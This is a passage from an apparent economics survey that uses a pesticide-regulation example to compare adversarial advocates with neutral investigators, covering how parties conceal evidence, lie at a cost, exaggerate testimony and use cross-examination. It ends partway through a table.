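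In Dur and Swank's model, a public-spirited adviser needs no payment for effort because it benefits from a better decision. It works hardest when it has no strong view beforehand, since new information is then most likely to change its advice. An adviser whose idea of the public interest differs from the policy maker's may slant its recommendation. Dur and Swank find that the policy maker still does better with such an adviser than with a paid consultant, as long as the adviser isn't too biased. They also find that competition can make advisers less willing to produce information.

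Concern for reputation is a less reliable motive than concern for the decision. In the model in Levy's *Careerist Judges*, judges contradict earlier decisions too often because they want to show that they are good at interpreting the law. Being paid by one side can also bias experts who have a professional duty to be impartial. The Augusta Free Press reported an experiment with forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, whose ethical rules require impartiality. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to rate sexually violent offenders as more likely to reoffend than those who believed they were working for the defence.

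### Advocates as a check on the decision-maker

Dewatripont and Tirole see a second benefit in advocacy: advocates will challenge a dishonest decision. Suppose the only evidence is of harm, but the regulator allows a third spraying as a favour to the pesticide industry. A single investigator that earns 8.3*K* for any change has no reason to object. The advocate for a cut loses its reward, so it will appeal if it can. The other advocate would do the same if the regulator wrongly favoured the residents.

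An advocate that earns nothing when the status quo is kept has less reason to appeal when the evidence is balanced and the regulator should have kept the rule. Beniers and colleagues' pay scheme would give it a reason to appeal, because it pays advocates for the status quo to keep them searching.

Iossa and Palumbo develop the argument with parties that have their own stake in the decision. As before, either one investigator looks for proof twice or each party looks once, and each look succeeds half the time. The decision-maker must follow any proof it receives. When it receives none, it still learns the truth from the hearing, but it may be dishonest and prefer the wrong decision. The losing party can then pay for an appeal, which uncovers any proof that somebody hid in the first round. If nobody hid any, the decision stands.

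Suppose half of all decision-makers are dishonest. With an honest investigator, there is no proof in 25 out of 100 disputes. A dishonest decision-maker knows that an appeal would find nothing in these cases and always decides them wrongly, so half of the 25, or 12.5, end in a wrong decision.

When the parties supply the evidence, they show no proof in 50 of 100 disputes, and in half of those one party is hiding proof that its opponent is right. The decision-maker doesn't know which disputes these are. Suppose it gains 1 from a wrong decision that stands and loses 3 if an appeal overturns it, while winning is worth 10 to a party and an appeal costs 1. If dishonest decision-makers always abused their power, losing parties would always appeal and the decision-makers would lose from the abuse, but if they never abused it, nobody would appeal and they could gain by starting. In equilibrium, a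 dishonest decision-maker abuses its power about 22 percent of the time when it has the chance, and a losing party without proof of its own appeals half the time. About 5.6 of the 100 disputes are decided wrongly, and appeals correct 1.4 of those, leaving 4.2.

The parties hide more evidence than the investigator does, but that hiding is why the decision-maker fears an appeal. Iossa and Palumbo find that when appeals are cheap enough for this check to work, punishing parties for hiding evidence is never worthwhile. The check would fail if the decision-maker investigated the case itself, since it would know when there was no proof left to find.

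The ranking reverses if the decision-maker has no discretion and must by law choose the status quo whenever it sees no proof. Dishonesty then no longer matters, and the investigator is better because it leaves fewer disputes without proof. Iossa and Palumbo suggest that this may be why common-law countries, which give judges more freedom, tend to let the parties supply the evidence, while countries with detailed legal codes rely more on official investigation.

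Appeals can improve decisions even if they rarely happen. Shavell (2006) argues in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* that adjudicators who can predict when a party would appeal will often decide well to prevent it. But the parties may not be equally able to use an appeal. In Friehe and Wohlschlegel's (2018) model in *Rent Seeking and Bias in Appeals Systems*, the possibility of appeal makes the favourite more likely to win and may increase what both sides spend on the dispute. Argenziano and Weeds (2018) find in *Bias and Negligence with Freedom of Information* that when outsiders can investigate a decision-maker more easily, the decision-maker may put less effort into informing itself, without necessarily becoming less biased.

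### Manipulation and garbling

Dewatripont and Tirole acknowledge that advocates may manipulate or garble information. In their basic model, advocates have nothing to hide because each looks only for evidence that helps its own side. Real searches are less predictable, so an advocate may find evidence it would rather hide.

Advocates also have a reason to confuse the regulator about each other's evidence. In 9 out of 100 spraying cases, both sides have good evidence, and the regulator should keep the rule. Either advocate would gain 4.8*K* by persuading the regulator that the other's study was unreliable.

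A single investigator is still tempted to hide evidence if its pay depends on the decision. An investigator that holds evidence for both causes earns nothing if it shows both pieces, but 8.3*K* if it hides either one. In those 9 cases, the regulator would then change a rule it should have kept, and no opponent would point out the missing evidence.

A court worried about distortion by the parties can appoint its own expert. Kim and Yoon (2019), in *Adversarial Bias and Court-Appointed Experts in Litigation*, find that such an expert reduces mistakes at trial, but that the parties respond by hiring biased experts more often.

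## Unpaid search: how much partisans investigate and what they hide

Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates search because their pay depends on the decision. Partisans such as pesticide makers and residents' groups don't need to be paid this way, because they already care what the regulator decides. The more a party cares, the harder it may search, but the more it also wants to hide results that hurt its case.

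How much a partisan investigates depends on whether it can hide results. If a maker had to publish every result, the regulator's estimate after a study would on average equal its estimate before, so the maker could not expect to raise the estimate by running one. Xu and Suen (2012), in *Investment in Concealable Information*, conclude that a party whose gain rises in step with the estimate will investigate only if it can hide some of what it finds.

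### One maker against a regulator that searches for itself

Suppose half of all pesticides are safe. A search finds evidence with probability *x*, and the evidence is right 90 percent of the time. Searching costs *cx*²/2, so each extra point of probability costs more than the last. The regulator cannot see how hard the maker searched or whether it found anything. The maker's payoff is the probability the regulator assigns to the pesticide being safe, minus the cost of searching and, if the maker hides evidence, an expected fine of 0.1.

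If *c* = 0.5, the maker in equilibrium finds evidence for 40 of 100 products, shows the 20 good results and hides the 20 bad ones. Of the 80 products without a reported result, 32 are safe and 48 are harmful, so the regulator puts their probability of safety at 0.4. Good and bad evidence are equally likely. Good evidence earns the maker 0.9 and bad evidence earns it 0.4 minus the fine, for an average of 0.6. That is 0.2 more than the maker earns without evidence. The marginal cost of searching, *cx*, is also 0.2, so the maker has no reason to search more or less.

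If *c* falls to 0.25, the maker searches until it is certain to find evidence, and it shows everything. Silence never occurs in this equilibrium, but Xu and Suen assume that the regulator would interpret silence as if the maker almost always had evidence, which here means a 0.2 probability of safety. Hiding a bad result would then earn 0.2 minus the fine, which is no more than the 0.1 from showing it. The maker would get 0.2 without evidence and an average of 0.5 with it, so searching is worth the cost even at full effort.

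If the regulator instead searches for itself at the same cost, it has no reason to hide anything, but it also has less to gain. Evidence reduces the average squared error of its estimate from 0.25 to 0.09, so it searches until the marginal cost reaches 0.16.

| Search cost *c* | Maker finds evidence | Maker hides a bad result | Error after hearing the maker | Regulator finds evidence itself | Error after its own search |
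|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 0% | 0.090 | 64% | 0.148 |
| 0.32 | 94% | 40% | 0.108 | 50% | 0.170 |
| 0.50 | 40% | 100% | 0.210 | 32% | 0.199 |

The ranking reverses when *c* is about 0.4. As searching becomes more expensive, the regulator more readily believes that a silent maker has found nothing, so hiding evidence becomes more attractive. At *c* = 0.5, the maker still finds more evidence than the regulator would, but shows only half of it.

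The table puts the maker's gain and the regulator's error on the same scale, and real makers may have far more at stake. If the maker's gain and its fine both doubled, it would behave at *c* = 0.5 as it does at *c* = 0.25 in the table, and the regulator would again do better to listen to the maker.

Heavier fines for hiding evidence can increase the regulator's error. At *c* = 0.25, doubling the fine to 0.2 leads the maker to find evidence only 80 percent of the time and hide half of its bad results, and the regulator's error rises from 0.090 to 0.138. The fine makes having bad results more costly, so the maker searches less. The regulator then becomes less suspicious of silence, so hiding bad results becomes worthwhile despite the fine. At a fine of 0.4 or more, the maker would hide nothing, but it would also stop searching.

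Xu and Suen cite a similar finding by Dahm, González and Porteiro. In their model, a duty to disclose clinical trials deters drug companies from running them. Europe's duty to give notice of commissioned pesticide studies could likewise discourage voluntary studies, but not those the regulator requires.

### Judges, advocates and expert witnesses

Kim compares the adversarial and inquisitorial procedures and finds that advocates work harder to acquire information than a judge who investigates the case herself. As in Shin's model, the judge also learns something when the advocates disclose nothing.

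The weakness of the adversarial procedure is that the advocates may have information that never reaches the judge, which Kim calls the communication problem. Kim finds that the inquisitorial procedure is more accurate when this problem is severe, even though the judge has less incentive to search. When it is mild, the advocates' extra effort and what the judge can infer from their silence can make the adversarial procedure more accurate. The table shows both cases, with the maker finding and showing everything when searches are cheap but hiding every bad result when they are expensive.

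The same trade-off arises when a court needs an expert witness. Kim (2017), in *Centralized versus Decentralized Institutions for Expert Testimony*, asks whether the judge or a litigant should choose the expert. For a given amount of advice, the judge decides more accurately with her own expert. But a litigant may hire an expert when the cost would deter the judge from hiring one.

In the example, an expert opinion that is right 90 percent of the time is worth 0.16 to the regulator but 0.3 to a maker that would otherwise be rated at 0.2. If the fee is 0.25, only the maker will hire an expert, so insisting on court-appointed experts would leave the regulator with no advice. If the fee is 0.1, the regulator will hire its own expert, and nobody can hide the opinion from it.

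In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi model a cross-examiner who tests the opponent to persuade the court that the opponent withheld evidence. They find that without appropriate safeguards, cross-examination makes the court's decisions worse.

### Advisers who expect to be proved right

The pesticide maker wants the same decision whatever the truth is. Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, instead study an adviser who wants the right decision but whose prior opinion about what it is differs from the decision-maker's. The decision-maker knows this and cannot pay for results.

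Suppose the regulator has to choose the width of an unsprayed strip between fields and houses. Its best guess is 50 metres, and the adviser's is 70. Each guess has a standard deviation of 20 metres, and so does the error in a study of how far the spray drifts. The regulator and the adviser would therefore each move halfway from their own guess to the study's result. Both measure the loss from a mistake by its square, so a strip 20 metres too narrow counts as a loss of 400.

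If the regulator automatically sees any result, an adviser who shares its opinion gains only because the study reduces uncertainty. The study halves the variance from 400 to 200, a gain of 200. The adviser who thinks 70 metres is right gains this too, and also expects to change the regulator's mind. Without a study, the regulator chooses 50 metres, which this adviser considers 20 metres too narrow. With a study, both move halfway to the result, so the gap between them shrinks to 10 metres whatever the study finds. The adviser's loss from disagreement falls from 400 to 100, which raises its total gain to 500. Che and Kartik call this extra incentive the persuasion motive.

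If the adviser can hide results, it has another reason to investigate. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the adviser has a result. In equilibrium, the adviser hides results between about 2 and 42 metres, and the regulator responds to silence by choosing about 46 metres instead of 50. For example, if the adviser showed a result of 30 metres, the regulator would choose 40. But the adviser would want 50, so it stays silent and gets 46. It would show a result of zero, because it would then want only 35 metres, and 46 would be too wide.

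An adviser that really has no result also gets 46 metres, which it considers 24 metres too narrow. Its loss from that disagreement is 576 instead of 400, so a study is now worth at least 676 to the adviser. Che and Kartik call the regulator's reaction to silence a prejudicial effect, and the adviser works harder to avoid it.

Whether the regulator should choose this adviser depends on whether effort changes the chance of finding a result. If it doesn't, an adviser who shares the regulator's opinion is always best, because that adviser hides nothing. Che and Kartik prove that if it does, some difference of opinion is better than none. An adviser with a slightly different opinion works harder and hides so little that the extra effort outweighs the loss from hidden results.

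A larger difference of opinion is less risky for the regulator when studies are accurate. A perfect study would settle the disagreement, so the adviser would have no reason to hide it, and any difference would help the regulator. After a noisy study, much of the disagreement remains, and an adviser with a very different opinion may hide so much that the regulator loses more than it gains from the adviser's extra effort.

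A different preference doesn't have the same effect as a different opinion. Suppose another adviser also guesses that 50 metres is right but always wants the strip to be 20 metres wider than it should be. A study doesn't change this gap, so if the regulator sees the result, the adviser gains only 200, the same as an adviser who agrees with the regulator completely. If this adviser could hide results, it would still search to avoid suspicion, but it doesn't expect to persuade anyone. Che and Kartik find that a small difference in preference may therefore not help the regulator.

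However, an adviser's preference and opinion can reinforce each other. An adviser who believes the right figure is 70 metres, and wants 10 metres more than the right figure, gains 700 from a study whose result the regulator sees. An adviser with the same preference who believes the right figure is 30 metres gains only 300, because they expect the evidence to go against their wishes. Che and Kartik call the first a zealot and the second a skeptic.

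If the adviser set the width, it would no longer have to persuade the regulator or avoid the regulator's suspicion, so it would lose both reasons to work harder. Even the adviser who believes in 70 metres would then gain only 200 from a study. This counts against letting the investigator decide.

### Adding a second searcher

In Milgrom and Roberts's model, opposed parties already know the truth, and each reveals what the other would hide. Parties that have to look for evidence may instead discourage each other from searching.

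At *c* = 0.5, the maker searched hard enough to find evidence 40 percent of the time. Suppose a residents' group now searches equally hard, with the same costs and fine, and wants the regulator's probability of safety to be as low as possible. Given the truth, the group's evidence is independent of the maker's. If the maker shows a good result, the maker expects the regulator's final estimate to average 0.9 whatever the residents do.

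Without that result, the maker's silence alone would put the estimate at 0.4. But a product that would have produced a good result is probably safe, so the residents will probably have nothing to show, and their silence will raise the estimate to 0.5. They will sometimes have something to show, so the average estimate is 0.47. Missing a good result therefore lowers the estimate by an average of 0.43 instead of 0.5, which gives the maker less reason to search.

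Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, prove that the more one expert searches, the less the others do, whether the experts have the same bias or opposite ones, provided that each expert's payoff is linear in the decision-maker's belief. The argument again rests on a party's expectation that more evidence will narrow the gap between its own belief and the decision-maker's. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, state this idea in general form for people who start with different beliefs.

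In the 2017 model, experts can hide evidence at no cost. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* shows that a party with no cost of showing or hiding evidence discloses the same results whether or not others are present, as long as its chance of having evidence is fixed. Adding a second expert can therefore leave the decision-maker worse off just by reducing the effort put into investigating.

When there is a fine for hiding, as in the pesticide example, adding a second party can also change how much each party hides. The table compares the maker alone with the equilibrium in which both parties search equally hard.

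| Search cost *c* | Maker alone finds evidence | Maker alone hides a bad result | Error with the maker alone | Each of two parties finds evidence | Each hides an unfavourable result | Error with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 0% | 0.090 | 100% | 0% | 0.055 |
| 0.25 | 100% | 0% | 0.090 | 72% | 100% | 0.118 |
| 0.50 | 40% | 100% | 0.210 | 32% | 100% | 0.195 |

At the lowest cost, both parties find and show everything, so the regulator does better with two results than with one. At *c* = 0.25, the regulator would do better to exclude the residents. When the maker was the only source, it searched as much as it could because silence would have looked so bad. With a second source, silence does less damage, so each party searches less. The regulator then finds it more believable that a silent party has no result, and both parties hide their unfavourable results. At *c* = 0.5,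 the maker was already hiding all its bad results, so adding the residents reduces its effort only a little and gives the regulator another source.

Xu and Suen find the same pattern, with one party better than two only at intermediate search costs. They also show that a single party is better when evidence is very accurate and search costs are low enough, because that party then finds and shows nearly everything the regulator needs. If the regulator wants two parties, opposed ones have an advantage, because two parties with the same bias would each search even less.

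### Whether to watch the search

A regulator could require parties to reveal which tests they run while letting them keep the results secret. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022), in *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, find that the decision-maker never gains from seeing which tests a party runs, and may lose. In their model, a party can design any test, though more informative tests cost more, and then decides whether to pay a third party to certify the result.

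Suppose a pesticide's safety is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and the maker's gain equals the regulator's estimate of that safety. Certifying a result costs 0.25. A test costs 0.4 times the average squared change it makes to the maker's own estimate.

If the regulator sees which test the maker runs, the maker runs none. The regulator's estimate is 0.5 on average whichever test is run, so testing would only cost the maker money. If the regulator cannot see the testing, it cannot assume that the maker ran no tests, because a maker that expected to be rated at 0.5 after silence would secretly test its product and certify only a very good result.

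In equilibrium, the maker runs a test that shows only whether safety is above or below 0.5. It certifies a pass, and the regulator then estimates safety at 0.75. It stays silent after a failure, and the regulator estimates 0.25. The regulator's average squared error is 0.021, compared with 0.083 when it watches the search. The maker's average payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.35. The maker would be better off promising not to test, but the regulator would have no reason to believe the promise.

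The regulator also benefits from a moderate certification fee. With these numbers, the maker searches only if the fee is between 0.1 and 0.4. If the fee is lower, the maker certifies the untested product at its average value of 0.5. If it is higher, the maker doesn't certify even a good result. Within this range, making tests cheaper never leads the maker to look for finer detail, because it gains nothing from separating one good product from another.

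Shishkin (2023) also finds that a party may choose a pass/fail test. A more reliable search raises or lowers the pass mark, depending on whether the decision-maker observes the search.

Whitmeyer and Zhang's result depends on the party gaining equally from every rise in the estimate. The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example was willing to run a test in full view of the judge because raising some defendants' probability of guilt to 50 percent was enough to convict them.

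Watching the search is more useful when the decision-maker cannot verify what the party says it found. Argenziano, Severinov and Squintani (2016), in *Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission*, study an expert who pays for a number of trials and can then claim anything about the results. A decision-maker who sees how many trials the expert ran can ignore the expert if there were too few. They compare this with the American rule that courts should hear expert testimony only if it rests on sufficient facts or data.

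The threat of being ignored can make a biased expert run more trials than the decision-maker would have run at the same cost. The final decision can then be more precise than one based on the decision-maker's own search. If the trials are hidden, an expert who runs fewer than the decision-maker expects still has to report in language suited to the expected number, much as a stock analyst has to choose from five fixed ratings. The expert then has a weaker incentive to run enough trials than when they are visible, so the result holds under narrower conditions.

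In both cases, the expert's bias must be small enough that its unverifiable claims reveal most of what it learned. A pesticide maker that wants approval regardless of the truth is too biased to meet this condition, however many trials the regulator watches it run.

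## Evidence that can be selected, distorted or overproduced

A party with several test results can choose which to show. If a pesticide's residue is measured ten times, its maker might show the lowest measurement and the residents the highest. Kobayashi and Froeb base their comparison on this kind of selection. Their adversarial court decides from the most favourable piece of evidence that each side produces, while their neutral investigator reports the average of a sample. Neither regime is always better, for simple statistical reasons.

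### Extremes against the average

Suppose the regulator wants to know the average residue in a river, and both parties hold the same ten measurements. Each measurement is equally likely to fall anywhere within half a microgram of the true average. The regulator sees only the lowest and the highest, and uses their midpoint as its estimate.

The midpoint has a variance (its average squared error) of 1/264, against 1/120 for the mean of all ten measurements. A typical error is therefore about 0.06 micrograms for the hearing and 0.09 for the neutral investigator. The midpoint does better because no measurement can be more than half a microgram above or below the truth, and the lowest and highest measurements usually lie close to those limits. The truth is halfway between the limits.

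Most measurements don't have such sharp limits. If they instead follow a bell-shaped normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 microgram, the midpoint of the extremes has a variance of about 0.19, while the mean has a variance of only 0.10. The extremes are now unusual results that give little information about the centre. Even with 50 measurements, the midpoint would be slightly less accurate than the mean of ten.

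The parties also need plenty of evidence. In the case with sharp limits, suppose each party takes five measurements of its own and shows the one that favors it most. The variance of the midpoint rises to about 1/101, which is higher than the variance of the mean of all ten. If each party takes ten, the variance of the midpoint falls to about 1/290, which is lower than the variance of the mean of all twenty (1/240).

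If one side searches more than the other, the midpoint is also biased. With normally distributed measurements, a maker that picks the lowest of 30 will on average show a figure 2.0 micrograms below the truth, while residents who pick the highest of 10 will show a figure 1.5 micrograms above it. The midpoint is then 0.25 micrograms too low. A regulator that knew how many measurements each side took could correct for this, but neither side has to disclose that number.

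### A jury that takes selected evidence at face value

Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, modeled an adversarial procedure in which the jury starts out biased and treats selected evidence as if it were a random sample. They found that the jury still reaches the decision it would have reached with full information, as long as both litigants choose to produce evidence.

A simplified version shows how this can happen. Suppose a pesticide kills bees in 75 percent of field trials. The residents and the maker both know this figure, but the regulator has to estimate it. Each trial costs 1, and moving the estimate by 100 percentage points in its favor is worth 64 to either party. The residents report only trials in which bees died, and the maker reports only trials in which they survived. The regulator naively counts the reports.

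The residents need an average of 1⅓ trials to get one report of dead bees, while the maker needs an average of four to get one report of survival. In equilibrium, the regulator receives nine reports of deaths and three of survival, so it estimates 75 percent, which is correct. Another report of deaths would raise the estimate by about 1/48, which is worth 1⅓ to the residents. Another report of survival would lower it by about 1/16, which is worth 4 to the maker. In each case, the value of the extra report equals its cost. The regulator receives the two kinds of report in the right proportions because the more common result takes fewer trials to find.

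A moderate bias doesn't change the result. Suppose the regulator starts as if it had seen two reports of survival. The maker then adds only one report instead of three, and the total is still nine to three. But if the regulator starts as if it had seen six, the maker has no reason to add any, and the estimate ends at about 65 percent. The result therefore depends on both sides choosing to produce evidence.

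The result also depends on how the regulator is biased. According to Botelho's *Strategic behavior at trial* (2001), Farmer and Pecorino replied in 2000 that if the bias multiplies the weight of one side's evidence, competition doesn't remove it and can make it worse. If the regulator counts every report of survival twice, each unit of evidence costs the maker half as much, and the estimate settles at 60 percent. The same happens if a field trial costs the residents twice as much as it costs the maker. Botelho also drops the assumption that the court follows a fixed rule, and finds that litigants adapt their evidence to the court's prior beliefs, which then affect the outcome.

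Parties can slant a case without hiding or inventing data by choosing how to interpret it. *Adversarial Decision Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) studies a court that must choose between two interpretations of the same evidence, one from each side. An interpretation farther from the most likely one is less likely to win but benefits its side more if it does. When the court cannot tell perfectly which interpretation fits the evidence better, its decisions are biased towards the side with the less likely and more extreme one. The bias disappears as the evidence grows or the court becomes better at comparing interpretations.

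### Lies that cost something

In all these cases the underlying evidence was genuine. Shin expected his theorem in favour of advocates to depend on that, and Vaccari examines what happens when the evidence may not be genuine. In Vaccari's model, two opposed parties both know the true state of the world and report on it to a decision-maker who must choose between two options. Each can lie, but bigger lies carry bigger penalties.

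Suppose every pesticide has a safety score between −1 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the regulator should approve it if the score is above zero. Getting its way is worth 1 to each party. A party that misreports the score loses the square of the difference between the reported and true scores, so it loses 0.25 for a lie of 0.5, and no party would tell a lie bigger than 1.

The parties cannot always be honest in equilibrium. If everyone expected honesty and the score were −0.1, the maker could claim 0.1 at a cost of only 0.04. The regulator would then see one report of 0.1 and one of −0.1, and would know that one party had lied but not which. If it approved the product, the maker would gain from lying. If it rejected the product, the residents could gain by claiming −0.1 when the score was 0.1.

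In some equilibria, the regulator still learns everything. In one of them, the maker claims the top score of 1 for any safe product but would not find that claim worthwhile for a harmful one. The residents report the true score, and the regulator approves only if the maker claims 1.

Vaccari considers such equilibria implausible. Suppose the score is 0.6 and the maker reports it honestly, avoiding the 0.16 cost of exaggerating. The regulator then has two matching reports of 0.6, but the equilibrium holds only if it rejects the product. To do so, it would have to believe that both parties had departed from their usual behaviour at once, and that the residents had exaggerated the safety of a harmful product. If it instead assumes that only one party did so, it will believe the residents and approve. The maker will then prefer to be honest, and the equilibrium breaks down. Vaccari proves that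 every equilibrium in which the regulator always decides correctly fails in this way. These equilibria also break down if there is a very small chance that the regulator misreads a report.

In the remaining equilibria, the parties choose at random between the truth and a range of lies. When both parties are in the same position, as here, and their reports conflict, the regulator follows the more extreme one. The table applies Vaccari's formulas to the example.

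| Distance of the true score from zero | Both parties tell the truth | Regulator learns the exact score | Regulator decides wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1% | 36% | 37% |
| 0.25 | 19% | 75% | 18% |
| 0.40 | 61% | 96% | 3% |
| 0.50 or more | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The regulator learns the truth more often when the score is far from zero, because lying then costs too much. If the score is 0.4, the residents have to claim a score below −0.4 to have any chance of winning, which costs at least 0.64. If it is 0.1, a lie that costs 0.04 gives them a chance. Residents who lie always claim that the product is harmful, so if they report a positive score, it must be true, and the regulator can learn the exact score even if the maker exaggerates.

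When the parties lie in this example, they tell big lies more often than small ones, because the example assumes that each further step away from the truth costs more than the last. If each step cost less than the last, small lies would be more common. Vaccari also finds that how often a party lies depends directly on its opponent's costs and gains, and only indirectly on its own.

### When the neutral investigator wins

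Averaged over all scores, the regulator makes the wrong decision about 10 percent of the time. An investigator that learns the exact score with probability *q* and otherwise guesses is wrong in (1 − *q*)/2 of cases, so it makes fewer errors than the hearing if *q* is above 80 percent.

Vaccari's decision-maker cares about the size of its mistakes as well as their number, so the investigator has to be more reliable to outperform the hearing. The hearing goes wrong mostly in close cases, where a mistake does little harm, while an investigator that finds nothing has to guess even about very safe and very harmful products. If the harm from a wrong decision is proportional to the score's distance from zero, the investigator does better only if *q* is above about 94 percent.

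Vaccari's general argument has the same form. Because the parties sometimes lie successfully, the hearing always falls short of perfect decisions by some fixed amount. A neutral investigation that succeeds often enough and is precise enough can come arbitrarily close to perfect decisions. So however costly lying is, some neutral investigation leads to better decisions than the advocates do.

On its own, this is a weak claim, since a nearly perfect investigator would beat any procedure that makes mistakes. It is stronger when the investigator is as well informed as the parties, as in Shin's comparison. The parties in Vaccari's model always know the truth, so an equally informed investigator would always be right, while the hearing in the example is wrong 10 percent of the time. If the same parties could not forge evidence, the hearing would always be right too. The hearing therefore does worse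 than the investigator because the parties can lie, and Vaccari concludes that Shin's conjecture was correct.

The gap depends on how much lying costs the advocates. If every lie in the example cost four times as much, the hearing would be wrong only 5 percent of the time. Auditing laboratories or punishing false reports could therefore make advocates nearly as accurate as a good investigator, but never perfectly accurate in Vaccari's model.

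### Exaggeration that the arbiter can correct

An arbiter who sets an amount of damages can choose a figure between two claims, unlike a regulator that must approve or reject a product. Emons and Fluet find that this arbiter always learns the truth from testimony, even though the witnesses exaggerate. The harm from lying is then what the parties spend on it. Emons and Fluet compare procedures by adding the parties' spending on testimony to society's loss from inaccurate awards.

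Under the model's adversarial procedure, the parties decide whether to testify. Under its inquisitorial procedure, the arbiter decides whether one, both or neither must testify. Suppose residents sue a pesticide maker for damaged crops. Both sides know the true damage, but the arbiter knows only that it follows a normal distribution with a mean of €100,000 and a standard deviation of €10,000. Testifying costs €10,000.

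First suppose that witnesses can only tell the truth. If nobody testifies, the arbiter awards €100,000. The residents therefore testify only if the damage is more than €110,000, and the maker only if it is less than €90,000. In the 68 percent of cases in between, both stay silent. The two sides never testify together, because one truthful witness is enough.

The parties' silence is often good for society too, since they stay silent when the award would be nearly right anyway. An arbiter who orders testimony must do so before knowing whether it will matter. But the parties still testify too much if accuracy is worth very little, and too little if it is worth a great deal.

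Now suppose witnesses can exaggerate. Exaggerating by €20,000 costs €10,000, and the cost rises with the square of the exaggeration. Like the maker that understated its residue figure, a party that the arbiter orders to testify exaggerates until one more euro of exaggeration would cost as much as it gains, here at €20,000. The arbiter corrects for this and makes the right award, but testimony now costs €20,000 in total.

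Parties spend less on exaggeration when they can decide whether to testify. The arbiter knows that residents who come forward have suffered at least €110,000 of damage, so residents with exactly that amount can tell the truth and be believed. Those with greater damage have to exaggerate to set themselves apart, but always by less than €20,000. Their average spending on exaggeration is about €2,800, compared with €10,000 for a party ordered to testify.

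| Society's loss if the award is €10,000 off | Hear nobody | Order one truthful party to testify | Let truthful parties decide | Order one party that can exaggerate | Let parties that can exaggerate decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €2,000 | €2,000 | €10,000 | €3,600 | €20,000 | €4,500 |
| €10,000 | €10,000 | €10,000 | €5,200 | €20,000 | €6,000 |
| €50,000 | €50,000 | €10,000 | €13,100 | €20,000 | €14,000 |
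| €100,000 | €100,000 | €10,000 | €23,000 | €20,000 | €23,900 |

When witnesses are truthful, the adversarial procedure is cheapest if an award that is €10,000 off costs society between about €4,000 and €34,000. Below that range the arbiter should hear nobody, and above it the arbiter should order one party to testify. If witnesses exaggerate, the range is about €5,000 to €80,000. Here the possibility of lying makes the adversarial procedure better over a wider range, because it raises the cost of compulsory testimony more than the cost of the adversarial procedure.

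The inquisitorial arbiter can also order both parties to testify and average their corrected claims. An extra euro of exaggeration then moves the award by 50 cents, so each party exaggerates half as much, by €10,000. Because the cost of exaggerating is proportional to the square of the exaggeration, each spends a quarter as much on it, or €2,500. In the example, the additional €10,000 charge for the second party's testimony outweighs this saving.

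If the charge for testifying is small and the damage very uncertain, the money saved by the inquisitorial procedure can determine which procedure is better. Suppose testifying costs €1,000 and the standard deviation of the damage is €40,000. Ordering both parties to testify costs €7,000 in total. If the parties decide for themselves whether to testify, one of them nearly always does and usually exaggerates a lot, at an average cost of about €8,000. The inquisitorial procedure is then cheaper however much accuracy is worth, since the arbiter can also choose to hear nobody.

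Emons and Fluet note that an arbiter who could also leave the decision to the parties would have the advantages of both arrangements. But every version of the model assumes that the arbiter knows exactly how much exaggeration costs. An arbiter who misjudges that cost might subtract €20,000 from a claim exaggerated by only €10,000, and the award would then be €10,000 too low.

### When lying is free

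If the parties can lie without effort or penalty, their reports in the approval example are cheap talk. Vaccari notes that the regulator can then learn, at best, that the score lies in the range where the parties disagree. If one party always wants approval and the other always wants rejection, the regulator learns nothing, because they disagree at every score.

Experts sometimes reveal more when their interests are closer to the decision-maker's or when the decision-maker has more options. Krishna and Morgan showed in 2001 that a decision-maker gains from consulting two experts with opposite biases, and that letting them rebut each other can bring out the whole truth if neither is too biased. Battaglini showed in 2002 that full revelation is possible when the decision has more than one dimension, because the decision-maker can rely on each expert for the part where that expert's interests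 don't conflict with its own. The decision-maker can also get the truth by responding to contradictory reports with a decision that both experts dislike. This isn't possible when the only options are approval and rejection, because one expert always gets what it wants.

### Does cross-examination correct false impressions?

In a courtroom, the opposing lawyer can question a witness whose evidence seems selective or exaggerated. The legal scholar Wigmore called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth", but warned that it can also make the truth look false. Fluet and Lanzi find that cross-examination creates as many false impressions as it corrects if the witness's own lawyer has no chance to respond.

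Suppose the regulator has 100 cases in which the maker has shown a favourable study. In 60 of them, the study is all the evidence there is and the product is safe. In the other 40, the maker is hiding proof of harm. The regulator doesn't know which cases are which. It approves all 100 products and makes 40 errors.

The residents' lawyer now questions the maker, who fails if the answers make it look dishonest. The lawyer cannot tell for certain whether the maker is hiding evidence, but can choose how aggressive to be. More aggressive questions cause more of the dishonest makers to fail, but also more of the honest ones. The lawyer wants as many makers as possible to fail, as long as the regulator still takes failure seriously. So the lawyer chooses questions that 36 of the 40 dishonest makers and 36 of the 60 honest makers fail.

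A maker that fails is now equally likely to be honest or dishonest, which gives the regulator just enough reason to reject the product. The regulator wrongly rejects 36 safe products and wrongly approves the 4 harmful ones whose makers passed, so it still makes 40 errors. The lawyer used the same method as the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example.

In Fluet and Lanzi's model, cross-examination also reduces the search for evidence. The party with the burden of proof searches less because its evidence is now less likely to succeed, and the opponent searches less because cross-examination gives it another way to win. Decisions then become less accurate overall.

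The remedy is redirect examination, in which the witness's own lawyer asks further questions. Suppose the maker's lawyer can clear 31 of the 36 honest makers that failed, but also clears 12 of the dishonest ones. The regulator then rejects 5 safe products and approves 16 harmful ones, making 21 errors instead of 40. A cross-examiner who expects this will avoid questions whose effect the other lawyer can undo. In equilibrium, the decision-maker learns as much as if it had asked the questions itself.

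In Fluet and Lanzi's numerical example, every case has one piece of evidence that is right 70 percent of the time, and half of the cases also have a second piece that is conclusive. The plaintiff has the burden of proof.

| Procedure | Plaintiff finds the evidence | Defendant finds the evidence | Honest plaintiff fails questioning | Plaintiff who hid evidence fails questioning | Correct decisions |
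|---|---|---|---|---|---|
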